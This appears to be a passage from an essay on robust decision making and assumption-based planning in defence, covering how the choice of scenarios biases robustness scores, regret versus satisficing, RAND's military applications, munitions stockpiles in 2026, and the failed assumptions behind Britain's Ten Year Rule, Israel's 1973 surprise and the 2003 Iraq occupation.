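Robust decision making lets analysts start without assigning probabilities to futures, but their choice of which futures to test can have much the same effect. Suppose a plan fails whenever demand grows by more than 4 percent a year. If analysts spread their runs evenly across growth rates from 1 to 5 percent, the plan fails in 25 percent of them, but if they extend the range to 7 percent, it fails in half.

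Agreeing on the range doesn't fully solve this. Demand that grows 1 to 5 percent a year doubles in about 70 to 14 years. If the analysts spread their runs evenly over the doubling times instead of the growth rates, the plan fails in only about 6 percent of runs instead of 25 percent, because far more of the runs have slow growth. Any measure that counts or averages futures depends on choices like this. The largest regret doesn't depend on how many runs fall in each part of the range, but adding one extreme future can change it greatly.

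McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, studied how much the choice of futures matters. They used a standard test problem about a town that pollutes a lake, with 4,611 possible pollution policies. They chose futures in three ways: in clusters around four very different futures, along a line from favourable to unfavourable conditions, and spread evenly. With each method, they made 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures.

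The robustness scores often differed by more than 10 percent between methods, but the policies usually ranked in nearly the same order. Using more futures made little difference. Planners can therefore be more confident about which plan is more robust than about a claim that a plan "succeeds in 80 percent of futures".

The result comes from one simplified problem, and all three methods chose futures from the same range for each input. McPhail and colleagues also cite an earlier study of airport planning, in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, but worse when they covered a wide range. Someone who wants a particular plan to win could therefore choose a range that favours it. Planners can guard against this by agreeing on the ranges before they see any results, then checking whether the winner changes when they widen the ranges.

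Testing a wider range of futures doesn't help if the model leaves out the thing that goes wrong. An army could test its plan in 100,000 futures with different budgets, enemies and weapons, but if the model always includes an ally's airfields, none of those futures will have the ally refusing to let the army use them. Searching the full range for counterexamples won't find this problem. Lempert and two colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that nobody can determine in advance every factor that might matter, so they expected users to keep adding new futures and strategies.

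Assumption-based planning can help here, because people reading a plan can notice a dependence built into the modellers' equations. Analysts can also run the plan through a second model built by someone else. Mogensen and Thorstad consider another possible defence, that a plan that does acceptably in every future people have thought of is more likely to avoid disaster in the others. They aren't sure whether they would endorse it. The argument seems reasonable when the unforeseen future resembles those in the model, but a plan can also do well in every modelled future because they all share one assumption.

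### Does robustness need probabilities after all?

Writing about climate change, the philosopher John Broome recommends a simpler approach. He accepts that the evidence does not settle the probabilities, but his advice is still to "do your best with probabilities and values", which means making a best guess and choosing the option with the highest expected value.

The main argument against this is that the best plan for one guess may be a bad one for other guesses that fit the evidence as well. In the three-plan example, a planner who gives the first future a 70 percent chance expects 77.5 points from plan A and 74 from plan C, a 3.5-point advantage for A. But if the evidence supports 40 percent equally well, she could just as reasonably have expected 55 points from A and 68 from C, which would put A 13 points behind.

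Someone who follows Broome can reasonably reply that a planner who can't decide between 70 and 40 percent can take the average, 55 percent. Plan C then has the higher expected value, about 71 to 66. Averaging takes her doubts into account and leads her to the robust plan without a new rule.

The two approaches conflict when the first future is very likely. If its probability is 95 percent, plan A's expected score is about 17 points higher than plan C's, but a planner who minimises the largest regret still chooses plan C. That choice would be hard to defend if the 95 percent were well founded. Lempert and his colleagues would agree, since they accept expected value when the risks are well defined. The dispute is therefore about cases in which the evidence doesn't support any single probability.

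In such cases, planners can consider a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence shows only that the first future has a 20 to 90 percent chance, and the other two remain as likely as each other. Plan C is best in about 62 percent of that range and plan A in the rest. It seems natural to call plan C more robust because more of the reasonable estimates support it.

But "more" requires a way of measuring the range. The 62 percent figure gives the part between 20 and 30 percent the same weight as the part between 80 and 90. This seems to assume that every estimate in the range is equally likely to be correct. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities in this way can average them into a single one, here 55 percent. The planner would then have a precise estimate, which the evidence was supposed to be too weak to support.

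Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply on behalf of robust decision making. On one view of probability, the right response to incomplete evidence is the whole range of estimates, and no single estimate is correct. On this view, the 62 percent describes how much of the range supports plan C, not the chance that plan C's supporters are right, so there is nothing to average.

Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that this reply succeeds. Researchers in the field often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. Most studies also count futures rather than estimates of probability, and exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to deny that treating those futures equally means assigning them equal probabilities.

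Planners could avoid counting by looking only at the extremes, for example by choosing the plan with the best expected score under the least favourable estimate. That rule also favours plan C in the example. But Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give too much weight to the most extreme estimates and ignore how a plan does under moderate ones.

The method is still useful despite this objection. Analysts can look for the conditions in which a plan fails without adopting a rule for choosing between plans, and someone who maximises expected value can also use the 64 percent threshold. The objection applies mainly when analysts present a count of successful futures as if it involved no judgment about how likely those futures are.

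### Settling for good enough

Robust decision making is often linked with satisficing, accepting an outcome that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, define robust satisficing as asking what outcome is good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. They argue that in very uncertain conditions, trying to maximise value may be self-deceptive.

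A planner could care about robustness and still look for the best option. An older rule, by the operations researcher Martin Starr, chooses the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why planners should instead count the estimates under which a plan is good enough, and they find an answer in voting theory.

They treat each probability estimate as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter supports only its favourite policy. If 60 percent favour a carbon tax with subsidies and 40 percent favour a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if someone splits the combined policy into two versions, with larger and smaller subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly, each version gets 30 percent and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable option. Most voters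 who accept one version would probably accept the other, so splitting the policy does little harm. This matters because people can divide almost any plan into as many versions as they like.

This argument also counts against regret, the measure researchers in the field usually use. Suppose someone adds plan D, which scores 150, 10 and 0, to the three-plan example. Plan D does so well in the first future that plan C's regret there rises to 70. Plan A's largest regret stays at 50, so adding plan D changes the winner from C to A, even though plan D's own largest regret is 80 and nobody should choose it on this measure.

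A fixed standard avoids this. If a score of 40 is good enough, plan C meets the standard in all three futures, plans A and B in two, and plan D in one. Adding or removing plan D doesn't change the results for the other plans. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, especially when planners are trying to prevent catastrophes. If a disaster made the planet uninhabitable and no available policy could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

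Lempert and colleagues have defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight. Regret is also useful for comparing plans that all miss a fixed standard. If the standard in the example were 60, no plan would meet it in the third future, although plan C scores 45 there and plan A only 10. Both plans would count as failures, but plan A would have higher regret because choosing it would make a bad future worse. Planners who use a fixed standard could add a second, lower one to separate disappointing results from disastrous ones.

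Satisficing can also seem too lenient. A plan that scores five points less than plan C in every future would still score at least 40 in all of them, but there would be no reason to choose it. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest first ruling out plans that fail the standard, then choosing among the rest on other grounds, such as by removing any plan that is worse than another in every future. They acknowledge a more serious gap in their argument. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but voting systems that use no standard could be better still.

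Evidence from real decisions would help settle the matter. Lempert and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that whether their method improves decisions would ultimately have to be tested empirically. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the effects of long-term policies are not yet visible, and that existing experiments mainly examine how people use and perceive the tools. Decisions with shorter horizons, such as which munitions an air force should buy, may provide evidence sooner.

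## What happened when armed forces used these methods?

Armed forces have used assumption-based planning longer than anyone else, so they should have the best evidence of whether it works. Success could mean that they adopted the method, changed a plan because of it, or did better in the field as a result. Adoption is fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that the method improved performance in the field, because nobody sees how the old plan would have done.

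### Who adopted assumption-based planning?

By 1993, RAND had applied the method mainly to two Army plans. Dewar and colleagues reported that the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used it and that its equipment and intelligence planners were studying it. The Army was also considering it for its long-range planning system. By 2002, Dewar claimed it had been used in all four main American services and at least two foreign militaries.

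A service could make this list after a single trial in one office, so the list doesn't show how many planners used the method routinely. Many of the applications were also proprietary, so outsiders can't examine them. Dewar was more open than most about his method's limits. He recalls that at a 1995 symposium on planning methods, sponsored by the US Air Force, he was the only presenter to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of his own method.

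The failed trial on the Army's list of equipment improvements, which had no budget limit, had already shown that the method doesn't suit every plan. Dewar and colleagues concluded that it helps most near the top of an organisation, with plans that look far ahead and are close to being carried out. Few plans meet all these conditions, since long-range plans from the top tend to be vague. Dewar's team recognised this problem but replied that a plan can be short on detail as long as somebody has already decided what to give up.

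Adoption may not last, either. In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, a RAND chapter for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Popper (2022) writes that organisations create foresight offices with much fanfare, then let them wither or abolish them in a reorganisation. The offices that survive have made other units want their work.

### Did any plans change?

Dewar's main military example is a change in Army doctrine. In his account, RAND found in 1987 that a proposed doctrine relied on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The Army then changed the doctrine to address the importance of that lead explicitly.

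Dewar's date is hard to reconcile with the 1993 report. It describes a very similar assumption, that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons, as unrecognised in the September 1990 version of an Army concept that RAND examined. Dewar may have given the year RAND began its work on Army 21, not the year of the finding. Otherwise, the Army had been told about the assumption and then forgot it, a danger he warns about in the same chapter. The change he describes was also one of wording. Stating that a lead is important may help to protect it, but it is not the same as paying for the research that maintains it.

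Davis writes that RAND's related approach, which combined a core strategy with shaping and hedging, contributed significantly to the thinking in the Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of strategy. The 1997 review summarised its approach as "Shape, Respond, Prepare Now". The slogan closely matches RAND's method, so the claim is plausible. But Davis helped to develop that method, and officials could have adopted the slogan without changing what they bought.

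### Planning for capabilities

In 2001, the Pentagon introduced capabilities-based planning. Planners ask what forces should be able to do in a wide range of circumstances, rather than in one or two expected wars, then choose what they can afford.

Davis illustrates this with a chart that RAND showed to many senior officials. Its axes are the warning time before a war and the size and competence of the enemy. In the mid-to-late 1990s, American forces would probably have failed in wars with little warning. Adding a fairly small force that could arrive quickly with precision weapons made success possible in many more of these cases, if other conditions were favourable, such as having effective allies. Planners who tested the new force only in their standard scenario could easily have missed most of its value.

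According to Davis, capabilities-based planning had major effects on the Pentagon but had two early faults. Planners sometimes refused to discuss scenarios involving specific adversaries, and they often failed to make the choices needed to stay within the budget. The first fault matters because nobody can judge whether an aircraft has enough range without knowing where it might have to fight. RAND had already seen the second fault in the Army's equipment list, which left the hard choices to whoever had to cut it.

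Analysts can't test every plan in thousands of futures, so Davis recommends first exploring the full range and then choosing a few scenarios, which he calls a spanning set, that represent its main challenges. For example, a study of rapid long-range strikes with conventional weapons found three kinds of demanding scenario: those that required a very quick response, finding mobile targets, or destroying hard, buried facilities. A force that could handle all three would probably cope with whatever arose.

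Planners can start to treat a spanning set as a new kind of forecast, though. Popper describes how the Pentagon agreed on its standard planning scenarios through a difficult negotiation among all the services and defence offices. Afterwards nobody wanted to reopen the set, partly because a new scenario might make one service's programmes look bad. Planners then stopped considering any uncertainty that the negotiators had left out. To prevent this, the Pentagon could agree in advance to replace one scenario each year, so that proposing a new one would not look like an attack on anyone's budget.

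### Why a list of assumptions is not enough

Analysts often deal with uncertainty by showing a policymaker their main assumptions, waiting for approval, and then presenting their results. Davis considers this inadequate even if the policymaker understands the assumptions and finds them reasonable.

Suppose analysts tell a defence minister that they have assumed 30 days' warning of an attack. She agrees that this is reasonable, and they show her that the army can move its brigades to the border in 25 days. She now knows that the result depends on the warning time, but not what would happen with ten days' warning or what she could do about it.

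Davis also wants analysts to make sure that nothing they left out because it was uncertain would critically affect their conclusions. They should identify reasonable hedges, such as storing equipment near the border, and make the minister aware of how much these hedges matter. In his vision, which he calls "somewhat radical", policymakers would agree to this standard and then require it of their organisations.

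This conflicts with some of the advice in the 1993 report. Dewar and colleagues suggested that an organisation with a strong, visionary leader might stop after the first two steps and give the leader a list of vulnerable assumptions from which to develop a vision. This saves a great deal of work, but leaves the leader without prepared responses to the problems on the list.

Even the list may lose much of its meaning by the time it reaches leaders. Popper cites the economist Herbert Simon's idea of uncertainty absorption, in which junior staff know how weak some of the evidence is, but leaders receive only a summary. An analyst might know that the 30 days' warning rests on one intelligence source, while the minister sees only the number.

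### Can uncertainty free leaders to do as they please?

The defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons objected to this style of planning in *The Problem of Uncertainty in Strategic Planning* (2006). He argued that leaders who lose faith in prediction have little to guide them except worst-case scenarios and what they already believe. Analysts who emphasise uncertainty to make leaders more open-minded can instead free them to follow their preconceptions.

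Suppose a minister wants a warship that costs $2 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion in one kind of war. Her analysts say the war is plausible and that nobody knows its probability. She can justify buying the ship as a hedge. If she disliked the ship, she could use the same analysis to reject it, because the budget can't cover every plausible war.

Davis notes that when Pentagon officials move money from one programme to another, they say they are accepting more "risk" in the programme they cut. This could mean that they no longer think that programme needs as much money, or only that any decision might turn out to be wrong. The phrase lets them avoid explaining which belief led to the cut.

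Robust decision making partly addresses this problem. Analysts can work out that the ship is worth buying only if the war is more than 20 percent likely during the ship's lifetime. To justify the purchase, the minister then has to argue to people who know the region that the war is that likely. Davis also recommends evaluating each option from several perspectives, each with its own beliefs and values. In one of his examples, the most expensive option looks good from one perspective and wasteful from another, so leaders can see which belief would justify the expense.

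Fitzsimmons could point out that deciding whether the war is more than 20 percent likely still requires a prediction. But this is easier than estimating the exact probability, since an expert who can't choose between 3 and 8 percent can still reject the ship because both are below 20. His objection is stronger against assumption-based planning, in which planners need only call an event plausible.

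Forecasts would not solve the problem either. Popper writes that planning teams tend to see encouraging signs in unclear evidence, especially after early victories, and that people can dominate a discussion by adding redundant data and model runs. A minister who wants the ship may be able to find a forecast that supports it. Popper recommends including red teams, which look for a plan's weak points, in the planning process, because people are reluctant to raise doubts late, when their colleagues are under pressure to deliver.

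### Army 21 after thirty years

Dewar admits that it is hard to measure directly how many surprises his method has prevented. But planners can check whether it drew attention to the right assumptions. The Army 21 experts looked 25 to 30 years ahead from about 1990, so the period they considered ended between about 2015 and 2020. RAND had identified four assumptions as vulnerable.

The Army kept a primary role in maintaining global stability, as assumed. It fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the United Nations did not replace it. The UN had about 100,000 peacekeepers in the mid-2010s, but member states supplied them, and it had no army of its own that could impose its decisions on a strong opponent. The assumption was only about the Army's role, so it held even if the American wars did not make the world more stable, as critics may argue.

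The assumption of at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility held up less clearly. In 2002, Dewar thought the American lead in long-range weapons had become more secure, though somewhat less relevant. In its 2020 annual report on China's military, the Pentagon told Congress that China had more than 1,250 ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had none, largely because a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union had banned them until 2019. It still had many long-range weapons on ships, submarines and aircraft, so the assumption arguably held overall. But in 2018 a commission that Congress had set up to review defence strategy warned that the United States might struggle to win, or might even lose, a war against China or Russia.

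RAND's third vulnerable assumption was that the new concept would cover most of the Army's operations. The experts had wondered whether the Army would take on more domestic missions, and in some years it did. In 2005, about 50,000 members of the National Guard and 20,000 active-duty troops responded to Hurricane Katrina. But counterinsurgency probably challenged the assumption more. In 2006, the Army published its first manual in 20 years devoted to counterinsurgency, after its soldiers had been fighting insurgents in Iraq for three years. RAND seems to have picked a weak assumption but given a less important reason it might fail.

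American long-range weapons remained effective throughout the period. They worked in several wars, and no opponent found a way to stop most of them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming made some satellite-guided American weapons much less accurate. The period had ended by then, but this was roughly what the workshop's participants had in mind when they chose technology that defeats precision guidance as a signpost.

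### What can the check prove?

By this count, two assumptions held, one held with a serious regional exception, and one arguably failed. RAND had called these assumptions vulnerable but had not predicted that they would fail. The two that held therefore do not show that RAND was wrong, and a failure is only weak evidence that its team had chosen well.

A fair test would also cover the 19 assumptions that RAND did not select. Suppose 6 of the 23 on the full list had failed by 2020. Four picked at random would have a 27 percent chance of including at least two of those six, so RAND's selection would have to do considerably better than that to show much skill.

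At least one assumption outside RAND's four also weakened. The Army's concept held that an enemy was more likely to come from a less developed country. This described Iraq and Afghanistan well, but by 2018 the Pentagon's official strategy treated competition with China and Russia as its main concern. If the Army had watched only those four assumptions, the one about parity might have led it to notice China's missiles, but it would not have been checking whether its most likely opponent had changed.

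It is harder still to show that the method improved the Army's results. The Army was already revising the 1990 concept while RAND studied it, and doctrine changed repeatedly over the next 30 years. If a later doctrine dealt well with a broken assumption, its writers may have learned from a war, a budget cut or a new commander rather than from the method. Dewar and colleagues recognised part of this problem, writing that following a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works unless there is a competing plan to compare it with.

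An army is unlikely to maintain two doctrines for 30 years to make this comparison, but it could run a shorter test. Two staffs could plan for the same war game, one with the method and one without it, and then face events that neither had chosen. With enough pairs of staffs, the army could see whether, at least in a game, those who used the method noticed problems sooner or lost less when an assumption failed.

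### Choosing weapons for twenty years of wars

A more precise test of robust decision making in defence concerned which air-launched weapons to buy. An air force needs a mix, because a long-range missile can hit a well-defended target from a safe distance but costs far more than a bomb. The best mix depends on which wars occur, their order, and how much money is available between them.

RAND had already applied exploratory modelling to the Air Force's choice of weapons and found that it could show how robust different options were and make decisions more flexible. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) extended the analysis to whole sequences of wars. They placed a fast model that assigns weapons to targets inside a "scenario generator", which produced many thousands of plausible 20-year series of military campaigns. They then tested alternative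 strategies for the weapons mix against these futures.

One strategy was robust over a wide range of futures. Its success depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing them after each campaign.

An invented example shows why those rules matter. Suppose an air force starts with 1,000 long-range missiles and fires 600 in its first war. Its factory can make 100 a year, and a second war four years later requires 800. If production starts right after the first war, the air force will have the 800 it needs. If officials take two years to agree on an order, it will have only 600. To make up for that delay, it would have needed to start with 1,200. Restocking promptly is therefore worth as much as 200 extra missiles at the start, and it costs nothing if the first war never happens.

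Analysts who model one war at a time would miss this, because each simulated war starts with a full stockpile. They would probably also overestimate how well a mix of scarce, slow-to-build weapons would perform.

Lempert and colleagues presented their study as a proof of concept and suggested how the Pentagon might build the method into its planning. The study therefore shows that the method can handle a real defence problem, but it does not show that the Pentagon changed its budget or bought a better mix of weapons.

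Three years later, the Air Force still seems to have been some way from routinely using the method to plan future capabilities. In *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) recommended robust decision making for this work, starting with a test on one investment decision. They proposed a mostly qualitative analysis lasting 8 to 12 months, partly because suitable models for technologies such as quantum computing and directed energy might not exist. At their workshop with the Air Force, participants raised concerns about the available models and whether the Air Force had enough staff and the right skills.

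Secrecy is another obstacle. Leftwich and colleagues advised the Air Force to set classification levels that would let analysts include important developments without shutting out the people who needed to see the results. If too few people can see the analysis, nobody may notice what the model leaves out.

### The stockpiles of 2026

The 2026 war with Iran showed how quickly stockpiles can shrink. In March, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the United States had plenty of weapons for attacking targets at close range but was steadily using up the scarcer ones it would need most in a war with China, including long-range and air-defence missiles.

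The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* reports that the number of Tomahawk cruise missiles fell from about 3,000 to about 2,000 during the war. The United States also fired more than 1,500 Patriot interceptors, leaving fewer than 830. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* cites Pentagon officials who said that about half of the Tomahawks and some other missiles had been used, a larger share of Tomahawks than the Council's figures imply. It attributes the pressure on stocks to the wars in both Ukraine and the Middle East, so the two estimates may cover different periods.

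Running out of missiles is another way the Army 21 assumption about long-range weapons could fail. The workshop had imagined enemies defeating the weapons with new technology. A planner who checked only whether the weapons were effective could have still judged the assumption sound even as the stockpile ran out.

The Pentagon has responded by ordering cheaper weapons in large numbers. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes several agreements with manufacturers since May 2026. The Air Force has requested more than 27,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years, and another programme is due to deliver about 10,000 ground-launched ones by the start of 2030.

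These purchases could hedge against running out of expensive missiles. But if the Air Force's missiles arrived at a steady rate, it would have only about 10,800 after two years, so a war in 2028 would come before most of them had arrived. Cruise missiles also can't replace Patriot interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Analysts could use robust decision making to test attack and defence stocks together across different sequences of wars and restocking delays.

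Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* (2026) expects restocking to take several years. It warns that a war over Taiwan could exhaust American stocks much faster than renewed fighting with Iran, but it considers the shortage unlikely to make China attack, because Chinese leaders will weigh broader factors. If the Pentagon relies on this judgment while it restocks, China's restraint becomes a load-bearing assumption in the Pentagon's plans. The Pentagon would then need signposts to detect a change in China's intentions, and a hedge it could have ready before the new missiles arrive.

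## Would the methods have caught the assumptions that ruined real war plans?

The armed forces that used assumption-based planning left little evidence of whether it prevents disasters. Another test is to take war plans that went badly wrong without it and ask where its five steps would have made a difference. Britain's defence plans between the world wars, Israel's before October 1973 and the American plan for Iraq after the 2003 invasion each depended on an assumption that failed. We can put the same questions to all of them:

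1. Had anyone written the assumption down?
2. Did anyone know it was weak?
3. Was there a signpost that would show it failing?
4. Was there a hedge?
5. Who could have acted?

### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919, the British Cabinet agreed to assume that the British Empire would not fight a great war for ten years. Defence spending fell from £692 million in 1919–20 to £115 million in 1921–22, according to International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*. Much of this fall would have happened anyway as the wartime army went home, and historians disagree about how much the ten-year assumption contributed.

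This assumption was stated openly, so nobody had to search for it. The War Secretary confirmed it in Parliament in 1922, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. The instruction even included a hedge. The prime minister told Parliament that the services should prepare to expand their trained units in an emergency (Hansard (1924)).

In 1928, Winston Churchill, then the finance minister, arranged for the rule to be renewed every year to hold down the services' budget requests. *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928), a Cabinet record, gives the new wording as an assumption that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years".

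The 1928 wording probably did more harm than the original 1919 assumption. In 1919, the services could have worked out when to start preparing. If a shipbuilding programme took eight years and war was possible from August 1929, work had to begin by August 1921. Under the 1928 version, the earliest possible war was always ten years away, so the same programme was always due to start in two years' time, and planners who followed the rule exactly would never have started it.

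For most of its life, the rule was right to forecast ten years without a major war. Britain went to war with Germany in September 1939, so the forecasts made in 1919 and July 1928 came true, and only those made after early September 1929 were wrong. But the rule gave the services no date by which they had to be ready.

The heads of the services knew the assumption was weak. In 1931, Field Marshal Sir George Milne, the head of the army, pointed out that his predecessors had accepted the risk of deep cuts because of the Cabinet's decision, and that the country could now mobilise only two infantry divisions and two cavalry brigades at first. Despite the provision for expansion, the army could not expand quickly. Industry had shrunk too, and every military supplier that closed made later rearmament slower. *British Naval Policy*, a history of the navy between the wars, describes how the lack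 of warship orders hurt shipbuilders, steelmakers and the specialised firms that made guns and ammunition.

The Cabinet had ordered a regular review but had not named any event that would end the rule. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and attacked Shanghai early the next year. The service chiefs protested again, and the Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932. Ministers therefore recognised Japan's attacks as a signpost and accepted what they meant within about six months.

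Funding took longer. Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament, dates the first report on the services' deficiencies to between November 1933 and February 1934, and the Cabinet's discussion of it to May–July 1934. By July 1934, 28 of the 90 months between the end of the rule and the outbreak of war had passed. An eight-year programme begun in March 1932 would have finished six months after the war started, and one begun in July 1934 would have finished nearly three years after.

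The main failure in this case was the lack of a hedge, followed by a slow response. The Cabinet could have paid to keep some arms factories open in the 1920s, or at least set a date for reconsidering their closure. But the rule existed to save money, and the minister in charge of the budget benefited most from renewing it.

### Israel and the attack Egypt could not make

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israel lost 2,688 soldiers in the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*.

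The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed the surprise partly on military intelligence's refusal to give up "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. Israel therefore seemed safe from both as long as Egypt lacked the aircraft.

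The conception was explicit and came with a signpost, since Israel could watch for Egypt acquiring the aircraft. But this signpost covered only one kind of war. Egypt's leaders had settled on a smaller war, in which their troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the other side, protected by anti-aircraft missiles. They could do this without bombing any Israeli airfields. Ezer Weizman, a former head of the Israeli air force, had argued earlier that if Israel did not destroy the missile sites, Egypt would be able to start a war whenever it liked.

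Step 2 of assumption-based planning, which lists every plausible way an assumption could fail, might have helped here. Planners would have had to ask how Egypt might attack without the aircraft, and Weizman had already given the answer. The Commission concluded that the conception had become obsolete in practice, which an organisation can easily miss when the event it is watching for never happens.

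Israel's hedge was its reserves, which made up most of the army's strength but took a day or more to call up. The hedge therefore depended on a second assumption, that a warning would come in time. The director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had assured the army that he could provide one. He gave a warning at about 4.30 a.m. on the day of the attack, according to *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, which sets out the Commission's partial report. He said the war would start at 6 p.m., but it started at about 2 p.m., so the army had less than ten hours to mobilise.

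Zeira's directorate was therefore responsible both for judging that war was unlikely and for giving the alarm if that judgment was wrong. Avi Shlaim's 1976 article *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* notes that the directorate's research department was the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence. Any mistake there would weaken both the forecast and the warning. The Foreign Ministry set up its own research department after the war.

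Egypt made the signs of an attack hard to recognize by presenting its preparations as an exercise. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that at least 93 percent of Egyptian officers didn't know about the attack two days beforehand. A spy who asked ten officers at random would have had about an even chance of finding none who knew, and their honest answers would have been wrong.

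Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria, a sign that was much harder to fake and that made sense if Moscow expected a war. Their departure had other possible explanations, since Egypt had expelled Soviet military advisers the year before. But Shimon Agranat, who chaired the inquiry, wrote to Zeira that he had failed to disclose this intelligence fully and to set the call-up in motion. Intelligence officers also had reason to keep quiet. An officer who warned just before the war that Syria would attack was reprimanded for it, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

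The leaders could have called up the reserves without deciding that war was likely. Suppose an unnecessary call-up costs $20 million, and being caught without the reserves would cost an extra $2 billion. The call-up is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1 percent. An intelligence chief who thinks the chance is 5 percent can truthfully call it low, and the government should still mobilise. But the chance may be above 1 percent in many weeks, and a country can't keep taking its workers away from their jobs. Mobilising might also alarm the enemy into attacking.

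The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* rejects the Commission's explanation, arguing that documents from the time disprove it. The article describes a diplomatic plan that Israel and Washington agreed on after the attack began, in which Israel would quickly stop the invaders and then take new ground while the United States delayed a ceasefire at the United Nations. If Israel's leaders were that confident before the war, the more important assumption was that their standing forces could cope with an attack. Keinon describes a similar belief within military intelligence, that Israel would easily defeat Egypt and Syria. People who expect an easy victory have little reason to hedge, even if they see the attack coming.

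On either account, Israel's leaders knew of the relevant assumptions. Intelligence staff misread the signals and withheld some of them, and the hedge could not work without a warning from those same staff.

### Iraq after Saddam Hussein

The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 defeated the Iraqi army in about three weeks. The planners' assumptions about the aftermath are unusually well documented. *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) published declassified briefing slides from 2002 in which military planners expected only 5,000 American troops to remain in Iraq by December 2006. At the end of that month there were about 135,000, according to The Washington Times (2006).

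One slide, headed "Key Planning Assumptions", listed the assumptions that a credible provisional government would be in place by the day of the invasion and that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons and not fight. RAND's *After Saddam* (2008), a study for the US Army, found that senior officials also assumed Iraqis would welcome the Americans as liberators, ministries would keep working, and Iraq's police and regular army would maintain order. Instead, the police and army went home, and looters wrecked much of what the invaders had deliberately left standing.

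The assumption about the police was load-bearing. RAND compared Iraq with Kosovo, where there had been about 20 peacekeepers for every 1,000 people. At that rate, Iraq's 25 million people would need about 500,000. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, planned for at most 250,000. If one Iraqi policeman or soldier could replace one American, the plan needed 250,000 of them to turn up for work, or 350,000 if there were only 150,000 Americans.

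The army staff calculated how many brigades they would need, but they assumed there would be a working local police force and considered only the units they already had. Analysts using robust decision making would also have missed the problem if they had built the same assumption into their model.

Several people knew the plan was weak. In 1999, Franks's predecessor, General Anthony Zinni, ran a war game called Desert Crossing, which ended badly even with 400,000 troops. In February 2003, the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told senators that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later, the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called that estimate "wildly off the mark".

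The ground forces headquarters had a red team, and some of the planning staff there also warned about the plan. By mid-February they had concluded that the invasion would create conditions that worked against its goals. They foresaw terrorists entering the country, rising crime and trouble from former members of the regime. They told their commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan. He kept the plan because he considered the Iraqi army the greatest immediate danger and did not have enough troops to deal with the other threats too, and nobody on the staff raised the matter again.

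McKiernan did order a separate plan in case the war ended badly. His staff revised it 15 times by the middle of March, and the final draft came out on 12 April, after Baghdad had fallen. Its writers still assumed that Iraqi officials would go on running local services, although that assumption had already failed.

The invasion plan also contained something close to a trigger and a hedge. Troops were to keep arriving until Iraq met a set of final conditions, including the ability to maintain its own security. Franks had told President George W. Bush that the American exit should depend on effective Iraqi government, not a timetable. But when American forces entered Baghdad, Franks and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, stopped the deployment of an extra division and other reinforcements. Iraq had not met the conditions, and nobody asked the planning staffs for their view.

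No single office seems to have taken responsibility for the occupation. Franks wanted Washington to handle "the day after" while he fought the war. Military planners asked the National Security Council, which coordinates American foreign and defence policy, for guidance on the occupation, but got it only in late March, after the war had begun. The Pentagon set up a civilian office for reconstruction eight weeks before the invasion. Participants at its main planning meeting in February asked who would provide security in Iraq but did not settle the question.

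In this case leaders did not act on the challenges they heard, and two of them cancelled the hedge. RAND concluded that planners must challenge even reasonable assumptions and make hedging actions part of the plan. This conclusion closely matches assumption-based planning, but it isn't an independent endorsement, because James Dewar was one of the study's reviewers. The researchers finished their draft in October 2004, but the Center for Public Integrity reports that the study was suppressed until pressure from the press and Congress led to its release.

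### What hindsight adds

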